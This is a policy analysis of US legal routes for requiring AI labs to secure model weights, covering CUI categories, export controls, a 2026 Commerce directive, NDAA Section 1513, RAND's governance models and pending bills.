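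**Export-controlled information** includes dual-use technology, meaning technology with both civilian and military uses, according to the National Archives' *CUI Registry*. The category would have fit the most advanced closed weights while an export rule covered them, for example if a lab had sent an agency technical details with a license application. A later National Archives registry list shows that the category can be either CUI Basic or CUI Specified. Export law binds a company directly, but the company's own technology does not become CUI merely because exporting it requires a license.

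**General proprietary business information** includes trade secrets, product research and designs, according to the National Archives' *CUI Category* page for it. This describes a lab's weights well, but the category mainly protects a company's information from careless officials. For instance, the warning in the Department of Defense's *General Proprietary Business Information* entry restricts what others may do with a company's submission. It would not require a lab to secure its own copy.

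The National Archives could add a category for model weights. GSA (2024) says that a new category needs an authority requiring protection of the information. That authority can be a regulation. For example, the only authority the registry lists for controlled technical information is DFARS 7012, a DoD regulation. An agency with suitable powers might therefore issue a regulation on weights and ask the Archives to list it.

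But a new category would not solve the main problem, which is that weights a lab trained for itself fail the first test. An agency that marked them as CUI anyway would break the rule, which treats it as "misuse" to mark information that does not qualify. DoD does not need the CUI label to require security for weights it buys, and the *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) directs it to develop such requirements.

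### Laws that reach a company's own information

Congress has sometimes required private companies to protect information they produced themselves. Three of the resulting regimes also have categories in the CUI Registry, which apply when an agency holds the information. The companies' duties come from statutes and regulations, so they do not depend on a government contract.

**Three regimes for private security information**

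| Regime | Source of authority | Information covered |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards Information | Section 147 of the Atomic Energy Act, added in 1980 | Detailed measures for protecting nuclear plants and materials |
| Sensitive Security Information | Aviation security laws dating from 1974, later extended to other transport | Security programs, vulnerability assessments and similar material from airlines, airports and ports |
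| Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information | A 2006 appropriations law, then a 2014 act | Vulnerability assessments and security plans for high-risk chemical plants |

A nuclear plant's owner, for example, writes the plan for stationing its guards and keeps it on site. Under section 147, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can still forbid anyone, including people who hold no nuclear license, to disclose the plan without authorization, and can fine violators. It can do this only if disclosure is reasonably likely to cause significant harm by making theft, diversion or sabotage significantly more likely, and it must use the minimum restrictions needed.

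An airline's duty to protect its security program is similar. The Transportation Security Administration's rules limit access to people who need to know the information, and they bind airlines and airports as well as officials. The statute also forbids the agency from using the label to hide a violation of law or prevent embarrassment.

The chemical program shows the risk of relying on temporary authority. When Congress let that authority expire on July 28, 2023, the Department of Homeland Security lost its power to enforce the program's security requirements.

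These laws are only partial precedents for protecting weights. They protect information about a facility's security, which a company rarely needs to share, whereas a lab runs its weights continually to serve customers. Nuclear plants and airlines also had regulators before Congress passed these laws. The Atomic Energy Act's category of Restricted Data is a closer precedent, because it can cover technical knowledge that a company developed itself. In 2001 the Department of Energy applied it to privately developed information about SILEX, a method of enriching uranium with lasers. But Restricted Data is classified, so a similar law would put a lab well above the middle tier.

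A law on weights would have to settle several matters that the CUI rule leaves to contracts or does not address:

- **Which weights it covers.** Congress could set a threshold for training computation, which is easy to measure, or for dangerous abilities, which are closer to the actual concern but harder to test.
- **Who must protect them.** The duty would have to follow the file to cloud providers, contractors and anyone else with a copy, because a thief needs only one.
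- **Who sets and checks the security requirements.** A ban on disclosure would punish an employee who leaked the weights but would not make the lab install an output limit.
- **What the lab may still do with its model.** The law would have to permit commercial use and say when a developer may publish weights.
- **How protection ends, and what happens to violators.** An agency would need power to inspect and impose penalties, and labs would need a way to challenge a decision.

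A ban on publication would also invite a constitutional challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. It is uncertain whether that protection extends to model weights, which are billions of numbers that no person can read. A law that required secure storage but let developers publish would be easier to defend, though it would not stop a lab from publishing the weights of a dangerous model.

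### Export control of weights

Export law already applies to technology that companies develop with their own money. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president regulate exports of technology whether or not the exporter has a government contract. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these controls.

In January 2025 BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which added a control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, as the Bureau of Industry and Security explained in the official abstract. It applied to models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg describes broad exceptions:

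- Companies with headquarters in the United States or certain allied countries could export covered weights without applying for an individual license, except to countries under an arms embargo.
- Open weights were exempt.
- Closed models less powerful than the best open ones were exempt too, even above the threshold.

BIS also planned strict security conditions for storing the most advanced US models abroad. The rule therefore came close to setting a security standard for privately owned weights, but only for weights stored outside the country. A lab could keep the same weights on a poorly protected server in California without violating the rule.

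The computation threshold would soon have missed models as capable as those it originally covered. Between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that trend continued, a lab could have matched a January 2025 model at the 10^26-operation threshold with about 1.5 × 10^25 operations by November 2026 (10^26 ÷ 2^(22/8)).

Labs never had to comply, because Commerce announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance date, that it would not enforce the rule. A year later, GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) found that the rule was still legally in effect, and that the announcement was itself a rule that Commerce had to submit to Congress. BIS formally removed the control on weights on November 19, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU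 Remote Access* (2026).

#### Access and possession

A lab can cut off a customer who only has access to its model, but not someone who possesses the weights. Export law has traditionally focused much more on possession than on access. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that BIS did not treat a foreigner's use of software on a US server as an export, as long as the foreigner could not download the software and received no code, license key or controlled technology.

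The 2025 rule blurred this distinction slightly. National Law Review reports that the rule presumed some cloud computing services would lead to an unauthorized export of controlled models, which in effect restricted what US cloud companies could sell to customers in China. The November 2026 rule also covers remote access, but to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the rule aims to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around limits on shipping chips. The rule tightened BIS's control of the machines that run models and ended its specific control on weights.

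### The June 2026 directive

On June 12, 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. According to the German broadcaster DW, Fable was widely available, while Anthropic had mostly restricted Mythos to vetted organizations. A US official confirmed that the letter containing the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

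The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that the order covered foreign nationals "whether inside or outside the United States," including the company's employees. Anthropic said the government had not given it specific details of the national security concern.

CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the directive did not require Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone. Anthropic did so to make sure it complied. A company that sells to the public generally knows a customer's email address and payment details, but not their nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised AI companies to consider whether they need internal controls to check customers' nationality.

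The directive restricted two privately developed models for 18 days, until the government lifted it on June 30. To impose it, the government did not have to show that the weights were CUI, amend a contract or wait for public comments. Export control is therefore the closest existing route to regulating a lab's own models, and it is much faster than the CUI program.

But the directive restricted who could use the models and did not require Anthropic to store the weights more securely. Blocking foreign customers may prevent some misuse and makes it harder for a foreign rival to train an imitation on the model's answers, but it does little to stop an intruder from copying the weights. The legal basis is also unclear from the public accounts. The control on weights was still in the regulations in June, but it covered transfers of weights, and BIS had long held that using hosted software was not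 an export.

The speed is a problem for labs, because a company cannot plan for a requirement that arrives in a letter and ends less than three weeks later. Public rules did not quickly replace such orders. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) described a new federal framework for AI models as a de facto licensing system and noted that the administration had not published the framework.

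### What designation would change

Designation would have modest effects for a model tuned for one military task, but much larger effects if Congress extended the CUI rules to a lab's main commercial model.

Unlike the machine shop's employees, a lab engineer who keeps a chatbot running for law firms and schools may have no "lawful Government purpose" for handling weights designated as CUI. Unless Congress explicitly authorized commercial use, the lab could lose its main business.

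#### Foreign-born staff

CUI status does not by itself exclude foreign nationals. An agency can exclude them by adding a limit on sharing from the CUI registry, such as NOFORN, which bars release to anyone who is not a US citizen. Export law can also apply, because it generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States as an export to their country. Unlike NOFORN, export law exempts permanent residents. Neither restriction affects foreign-born staff who have become US citizens.

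For a frontier lab, the choice of dissemination limit could matter more than the 110 security requirements. An engineer on a temporary visa might be able to work on CUI weights that carry no such limit, need an export license to work on export-controlled weights, and have no access to weights marked NOFORN. If the lab had to remove such engineers from its most important project, it might lose people who know how to secure the weights as well as people who know how to improve them.

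#### Publication

A contractor could not release CUI weights without the agency's approval. This is sensible for a model that finds missile launchers, but it could also restrict research papers. A paper that reports the model's accuracy on school exams probably reveals nothing controlled, but one that prints part of the weights, or describes them in enough detail to reproduce them, could count as re-use. The rule gives little guidance on where the line falls, so researchers who study a model's inner workings would need to agree with the agency on what is controlled before they start.

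#### Cloud hosting and overseas data centers

A lab that rents its servers would have to consider the cloud provider's staff as well as its own. A foreign administrator who can read the weights raises the same nationality problem as a foreign researcher. Export law has an exception for unclassified files with strong end-to-end encryption, if the owner does not deliberately store them in Russia or a country under a US arms embargo. The exception covers an encrypted backup but not a model in use, because the server has to decrypt the weights to run it.

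The CUI rule does not expressly require companies to keep CUI in the United States. But if an agency banned release to foreigners, a lab could hardly put the weights in a foreign data center with local staff. It would have to serve foreign customers from the United States, probably with somewhat slower responses, or send American employees to run the equipment abroad. Keeping the weights in fewer locations would leave fewer copies to steal, so designation might improve security in a way that has little to do with SP 800-171.

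#### Lifting control

The lab could ask the designating agency to lift the controls, but could not lift them itself, even if it believed its model had become harmless. Officials have little to gain from agreeing, since they would take the blame if someone later misused the model.

An expiry date would reduce this problem. The rule already directs agencies to include a date or event for ending control where feasible. A date two years away might suit a model that rivals will soon overtake. An event would be harder to use, because any authorized holder must be able to verify that it has happened. "When an equally capable open model appears" would probably fail that requirement, since experts could easily disagree about whether one had.

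## Ways to impose a graded security regime on AI labs

Most of a lab's weights fall outside the CUI program, but Congress has given DoD another way to regulate the security of the AI it buys. Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which became law on December 18, 2025, orders DoD to develop a security framework for AI and apply it to contractors, whether or not the weights are CUI.

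### Section 1513

Congress defined the covered technology as any AI system that DoD acquires, plus all the components involved in developing and deploying it, including source code, model weights, training data, details of the training methods, and evaluation software. If DoD buys access to a commercial chatbot, the weights on the lab's own servers are therefore probably covered, although a lab could argue that buying a subscription is not the same as acquiring the system. The lab's next model would stay outside the framework until DoD bought it.

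The requirements would bind any company that develops, deploys, stores or hosts covered technology under an agreement with DoD, so a cloud provider could have duties as well as the lab. The framework has to address:

- risks to and from DoD's own workforce, including insider threats
- supply chain risks, such as counterfeit parts and poisoned training data (data that an attacker has altered to corrupt the model)
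- deliberate tampering with AI systems
- theft or accidental exposure of systems or data
- security management, including continuous monitoring and incident reporting

The item on insiders names only DoD's workforce, although a lab's researchers have much closer access to the weights. DoD would have to address the threat from those researchers as part of the risk of theft.

Protection must be proportional to the risk to national security or foreign policy if someone stole or tampered with the technology. DoD must prioritize the most capable systems. The strictest tier must offer protection similar to that of national security systems, the government computers used for intelligence, weapons and classified information. Congress therefore wanted DoD to build on its rules for unclassified information but go well beyond them for the most valuable models.

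Section 1513 requires DoD, as far as feasible, to draw on NIST's SP 800 series, including SP 800-171 and SP 800-172, and to design the framework as an extension of existing programs such as CMMC. DoD must then amend the DFARS, "or take other similar action," to make contractors comply. *AI Supply Chain and Security*, by the law firm Freshfields, concluded that DoD was unlikely to abandon CMMC, because Congress seemed to regard it as the natural platform for AI security. But Section 1513 does not require outside assessment, so DoD could comply by adding AI requirements to a self-assessment.

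DoD must also weigh the benefits of each requirement against its drawbacks, including slower AI development and deployment. Congress gave no formula for this. For example, an output limit that keeps weights from leaving a lab might slow research by weeks, and DoD would have to decide how much delay the protection justifies.

Congress set no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. It asked only for a status update within 180 days, by June 16, 2026. Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) points out that CMMC also began with a provision in a defense authorization act and took years to finalize. The first contract requirements came almost six years after that act. At the same pace, the AI rules would reach contracts in late 2031.

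### What DoD has delivered

DoD had a second AI task due on June 16, a department-wide security policy for the AI it uses. The requirement comes from Section 1512, reproduced in AGORA's database entry *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025). The policy must cover threats specific to AI, including model extraction, in which an attacker uses queries to imitate a model. SP 800-171 does little to prevent model extraction. DoD also had to review its AI security practices and report the results to Congress by August 31, including any gaps and any new powers it needed.

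Public accounts do not make clear whether DoD met these deadlines. Elevate's *AI Framework for CMMC*, a vendor's guide written after the July suspension, describes the Section 1513 framework as unfinished and notes that the June date had passed, but does not indicate that DoD sent the update. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece published about three weeks before the August deadline, describes the Section 1512 report as still outstanding. DoD may have sent Congress either document on time without publishing it.

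The suspension of outside assessment matters more for Section 1513. According to DoD CIO, CMMC "may only require self-assessments" for now. If DoD added AI requirements to the program today, labs would assess themselves, and DoD could not require Level 3, the only level designed with state attackers in mind. DoD also has good reason to settle the reform of CMMC before adding to it. It could avoid the problem by putting AI requirements directly into the DFARS, as it did for CUI in DFARS 7012.

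Section 1512 is not legally tied to CMMC, so the suspension did not change DoD's duties under Section 1512. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes the Section 1512 policy as an extension of existing cybersecurity frameworks, but that wording comes from Section 1513. The same summary covers Section 6601, which directs the National Security Agency (NSA) to write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states. That guidance could help DoD design its strictest tier, but it would not bind a lab on its own.

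### RAND's four models

Contracts are only one way to make labs adopt security measures. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a RAND study, set out four:

- **Government-enforced standards.** Congress passes a law covering all developers of high-risk models, and a regulator in the Commerce Department inspects them.
- **Authorization for federal use.** Developers that want to supply federal agencies must pass an outside assessment and obtain the government's authorization.
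- **Industry certification.** Labs form a consortium that sets standards and certifies members after an outside audit.
- **Self-regulation with collaboration.** Labs choose their own measures, and the government helps with standards, intelligence about attackers, staff vetting and test attacks.

**RAND's ratings of the four models**

| Model | Security achieved | Likelihood of compliance | Success in limiting the burden on industry |
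|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | High | High | Low |
| Authorization for federal use | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
| Self-regulation with collaboration | Low | Low | High |

RAND considered the first model the most likely to protect labs against state attackers. In its worked example, developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations would face regular audits and test attacks by government teams, meant to bring their security to roughly SL3 to SL4. A lab that failed would typically have 30 days to fix a critical problem and 90 days for a moderate one. Fines for the worst violations would start at $10 million and could grow by $5 million a day, up to a cap such as 2 percent of annual revenue. A lab with $5 billion in revenue would reach its $100 million cap after 18 days. By comparison, the largest cybersecurity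 settlement with a contractor under the False Claims Act is $13 million.

The ratings are judgments because Mitch and colleagues had too little public data on security outcomes to determine which kind of regime works best. Few of their 17 interviews were with current lab employees.

The study does not include CMMC among its case studies. Its text counts seven existing regimes, but one table lists eight: nuclear and chemical plants, the electric grid, health records, payment cards, cloud services, classified contracts and DFARS 7012. The study discusses CMMC mainly under DFARS 7012, as DoD's response to the failure of self-attestation. That account is partly wrong because it links self-attestation to the first version of CMMC, which would have required outside certification for every contractor. The study also predates the suspension, so its medium rating for the procurement model does not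 account for the possibility that the buyer will stop checking.

### Where the 2026 proposals fall

The White House has chosen voluntary collaboration. Under a framework described in Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models*, developers can give officials up to 30 days' early access to a model, and the officials test its hacking abilities against a classified benchmark. The executive order behind the framework requires safeguards for the models developers submit, but the tests don't measure how well a lab protects its models.

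A Senate bill from Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, would impose security requirements through procurement. It would apply to companies with DoD deals for AI worth $100 million or more, according to *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). These companies would have to report their security measures and who has access to their weights, certify at least every 90 days that this information is still accurate, and report any theft of weights within 72 hours. DoD would be relying on self-attestation unless it also sent inspectors.

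The FRONTIER Act would bind labs whether or not they sell to the government. Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) introduced it in July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in House committees. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the "critical safety incidents" that the bill covers include theft of model weights and unauthorized access to them.

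The largest developers would have to undergo ongoing assessments by private "independent verification organizations," according to the legislation tracker BillTrack50. PolicyRisk puts the threshold for these developers at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, which probably only a handful of companies meet. The Commerce Department would license the verification organizations and, according to the publication Policy Gradients, set minimum technical qualifications and require independence from clients. Roll Call reported that a June draft would have required developers' safety frameworks to cover the cybersecurity of unpublished weights, with assessors verifying compliance twice a year.

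Anthropic has circulated a rival bill, which Politico published in October. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and could accept payment from the labs they evaluate, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. They would have to report an imminent risk within 72 hours. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, objects that evaluators would need no license and could certify themselves, and that the department could never set standards for them. But he considers the draft's provisions on labs' security protocols an improvement on the FRONTIER Act.

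An Anthropic spokesperson said its draft bill represents the company's June proposals, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic wanted governments and industry to develop qualified evaluators by "setting standards for them." Under that policy, the evaluator reviews a lab's model evaluations and risk reports, while the lab tests its own defenses and gives a designated agency details of its security on request. Anthropic has since suggested that later proposals will address some criticism of the draft.

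**Measures and proposals on lab security**

| Measure | Closest RAND model | Outside check on the lab |
|---|---|---|
| White House framework | Self-regulation with collaboration | None; officials test the model |
| Section 1513 | Authorization for federal use | DoD has yet to decide |
| Banks-Gillibrand bill | Authorization for federal use | The company certifies its own reports |
| Anthropic's draft | Government-enforced standards, with lighter checks | Private evaluators without a license |
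| FRONTIER Act | Government-enforced standards | Licensed private assessors |

The FRONTIER Act's system of checks is the most like CMMC's, because companies would hire private assessors that the government has approved either directly or through an accreditation body.

### Which contractor lessons carry over

#### Assessors and costs

DoD needed enough assessors for tens of thousands of companies, whereas a regime for frontier labs might cover a dozen. Suppose that assessing a lab takes 2,000 hours, ten times what DoD assumed for a larger contractor, and that each lab has two assessments a year:

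12 labs × 2 assessments × 2,000 hours = 48,000 hours

This would require about 27 full-time people, at 1,800 hours each. The CMMC system had 633 certified assessors in December 2025, which is more than enough, but the right expertise could be hard to find. Few people can judge whether an output limit would hold up against a foreign intelligence service, and the labs want to hire them too.

The assessor's fee would also be minor for a large lab. At ten times DoD's highest estimate, an assessment would cost about $1.2 million. Six assessments over three years would cost about 0.07 percent of the $10 billion that a company at the FRONTIER Act's top threshold spends on AI in that time. Revenue and spending thresholds would spare small companies, though a small company might still build a model worth stealing.

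Delay would hurt labs more than fees would. DoD suspended Phase 2 after complaints about the burden on small suppliers, and a regime for labs could fail just as easily if officials came to believe it was helping Chinese competitors catch up. Section 1513 already requires DoD to consider the harm delay would cause.

#### Stronger attackers

The contractor audits found that companies lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. Labs need outside checks for the same gaps, but passing those checks wouldn't show that a lab could resist a year-long attack by 100 specialists. To test that, a regulator would need skilled teams that try to steal the model weights.

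Mitch and colleagues suggest combining fixed requirements with broader goals, such as preventing sophisticated state attackers from copying weights. Judging whether a company has met such a goal takes time and expertise, which makes it impractical for a large industry, but a regulator with only a dozen labs to oversee could study each one closely.

Timing also matters more for AI labs. A three-year certificate would outlast several generations of models, and a lab might add data centers every few months. Fraud cases take years, so penalties come too late to protect model weights. CMMC's principle that a company must qualify before it wins a contract therefore carries over well. The equivalent for labs would be a check before they train or deploy a model above a certain capability level.

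#### Leverage through contracts

DoD can impose requirements on the machine shop because the shop needs its orders, but a frontier lab may not need them. Vincent reports that in 2025 DoD announced contracts with four AI companies worth up to $200 million each. One such contract would be at most 4 percent of revenue for a company that took in $5 billion over three years, the FRONTIER Act's top threshold. If the security rules were expensive enough, the company could decline the work.

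DoD can also end the relationship. After a dispute with Anthropic over limits on military uses of its models, DoD announced agreements with eight other technology companies in May 2026. Like DFARS 7012, Section 1513 does not apply to a lab without an agreement with DoD.

Even when a contract applies, DoD has mixed motives as the buyer. It suspended outside assessment largely because it feared losing suppliers, and it is now in a hurry to deploy AI. With only a few frontier labs to choose from, it would struggle to turn one away for poor security.

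Large contractors can keep pressing their suppliers to get certified when DoD eases its own pressure. L3Harris Missile Solutions, for example, had asked certain suppliers for proof of certification by July 30, 2026, and Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026) notes that nothing in DoD's July memorandum required it to drop the demand. A frontier lab has no larger contractor above it. Its business customers could ask for an outside assessment, but they have less reason to insist, because most of the harm from stolen weights would fall on other people.

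#### Fraud liability

A lab that lied to DoD about its security to win a contract could face the same kind of case MORSECORP did. Certifications every 90 days under the Banks-Gillibrand bill would give prosecutors specific, dated statements to compare with the lab's actual security.

The False Claims Act applies only to claims for government money. A lab with no federal business could overstate its security to a regulator without violating the Act, so Congress would have to pass a new law to penalize this. Congress should also consider rewarding whistleblowers. Insiders brought most of the main contractor cases under the False Claims Act, which pays them a share of the recovery. RAND's example would protect whistleblowers from retaliation but not reward them. Labs, like other large organizations, have enough security staff for whistleblowing to work.

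### Who should check a dozen labs

Self-attestation is the cheapest option and could start immediately. Secureframe reports that the government's proposed CUI rule for civilian contracts would rely on it, with no outside assessment. But its record is poor. Besides DoD's experience, Mitch and colleagues cite the health privacy law HIPAA, under which the government relied mainly on self-assessments until its audits found widespread noncompliance. Labs have more expertise than a small clinic or machine shop, so they would misunderstand fewer requirements, but they would still be tempted to report unfinished work as complete, especially when racing competitors.

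Private assessors would be outsiders, but their conflict of interest would be worse than in CMMC. DoD expected 76,598 companies to need certificates, or roughly 740 for each of the 103 C3PAOs authorized by April 2026, so an assessor that lost one client would lose little income. If four firms split a dozen labs evenly, each would lose a third of that business if one lab left. Charlie Bullock of the research organization LawAI, quoted by Hashim, expects auditors under Anthropic's draft to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits."

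Licensing assessors would help because a regulator could remove careless ones, but only if it noticed their carelessness. In the payment card industry, some scanning tools used to verify compliance missed known flaws, and companies with serious weaknesses received certificates. Assessors also have a conflict of interest if the labs they assess choose and pay them. A regulator could reduce this conflict by assigning an assessor to each lab and paying the assessors from fees collected from all the labs.

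Government assessors do not depend on a lab for their next contract. They can use classified intelligence about how foreign states attack and call on NSA's red teams. DIBCAC showed at LOGZONE that a small government team can find problems that a self-assessment does not reveal. Even at $500,000 each, the 27 assessors in the earlier estimate would cost only $13.5 million a year.

The government often neglects such teams. Between 2010 and 2023, the number of HIPAA investigators fell by 30 percent while complaints and incidents rose substantially, and the Department of Homeland Security left its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants unchanged for more than a decade. Inspections also depend on politics. An administration could stop them with a memorandum, as DoD did in July 2026, or use them against a lab with which it had an unrelated dispute. The inspectors' files would describe every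 major lab's weaknesses, so the files would need protection at least as strong as the labs' own.

Government assessors still look like the best choice for a dozen labs, with private specialists working for the regulator where it lacks expertise. Congress could reduce the political risks by setting a minimum number of inspections in law and giving labs a right to appeal. Labs could certify their own compliance between inspections, and a government team could check at each inspection whether the last certification was true.
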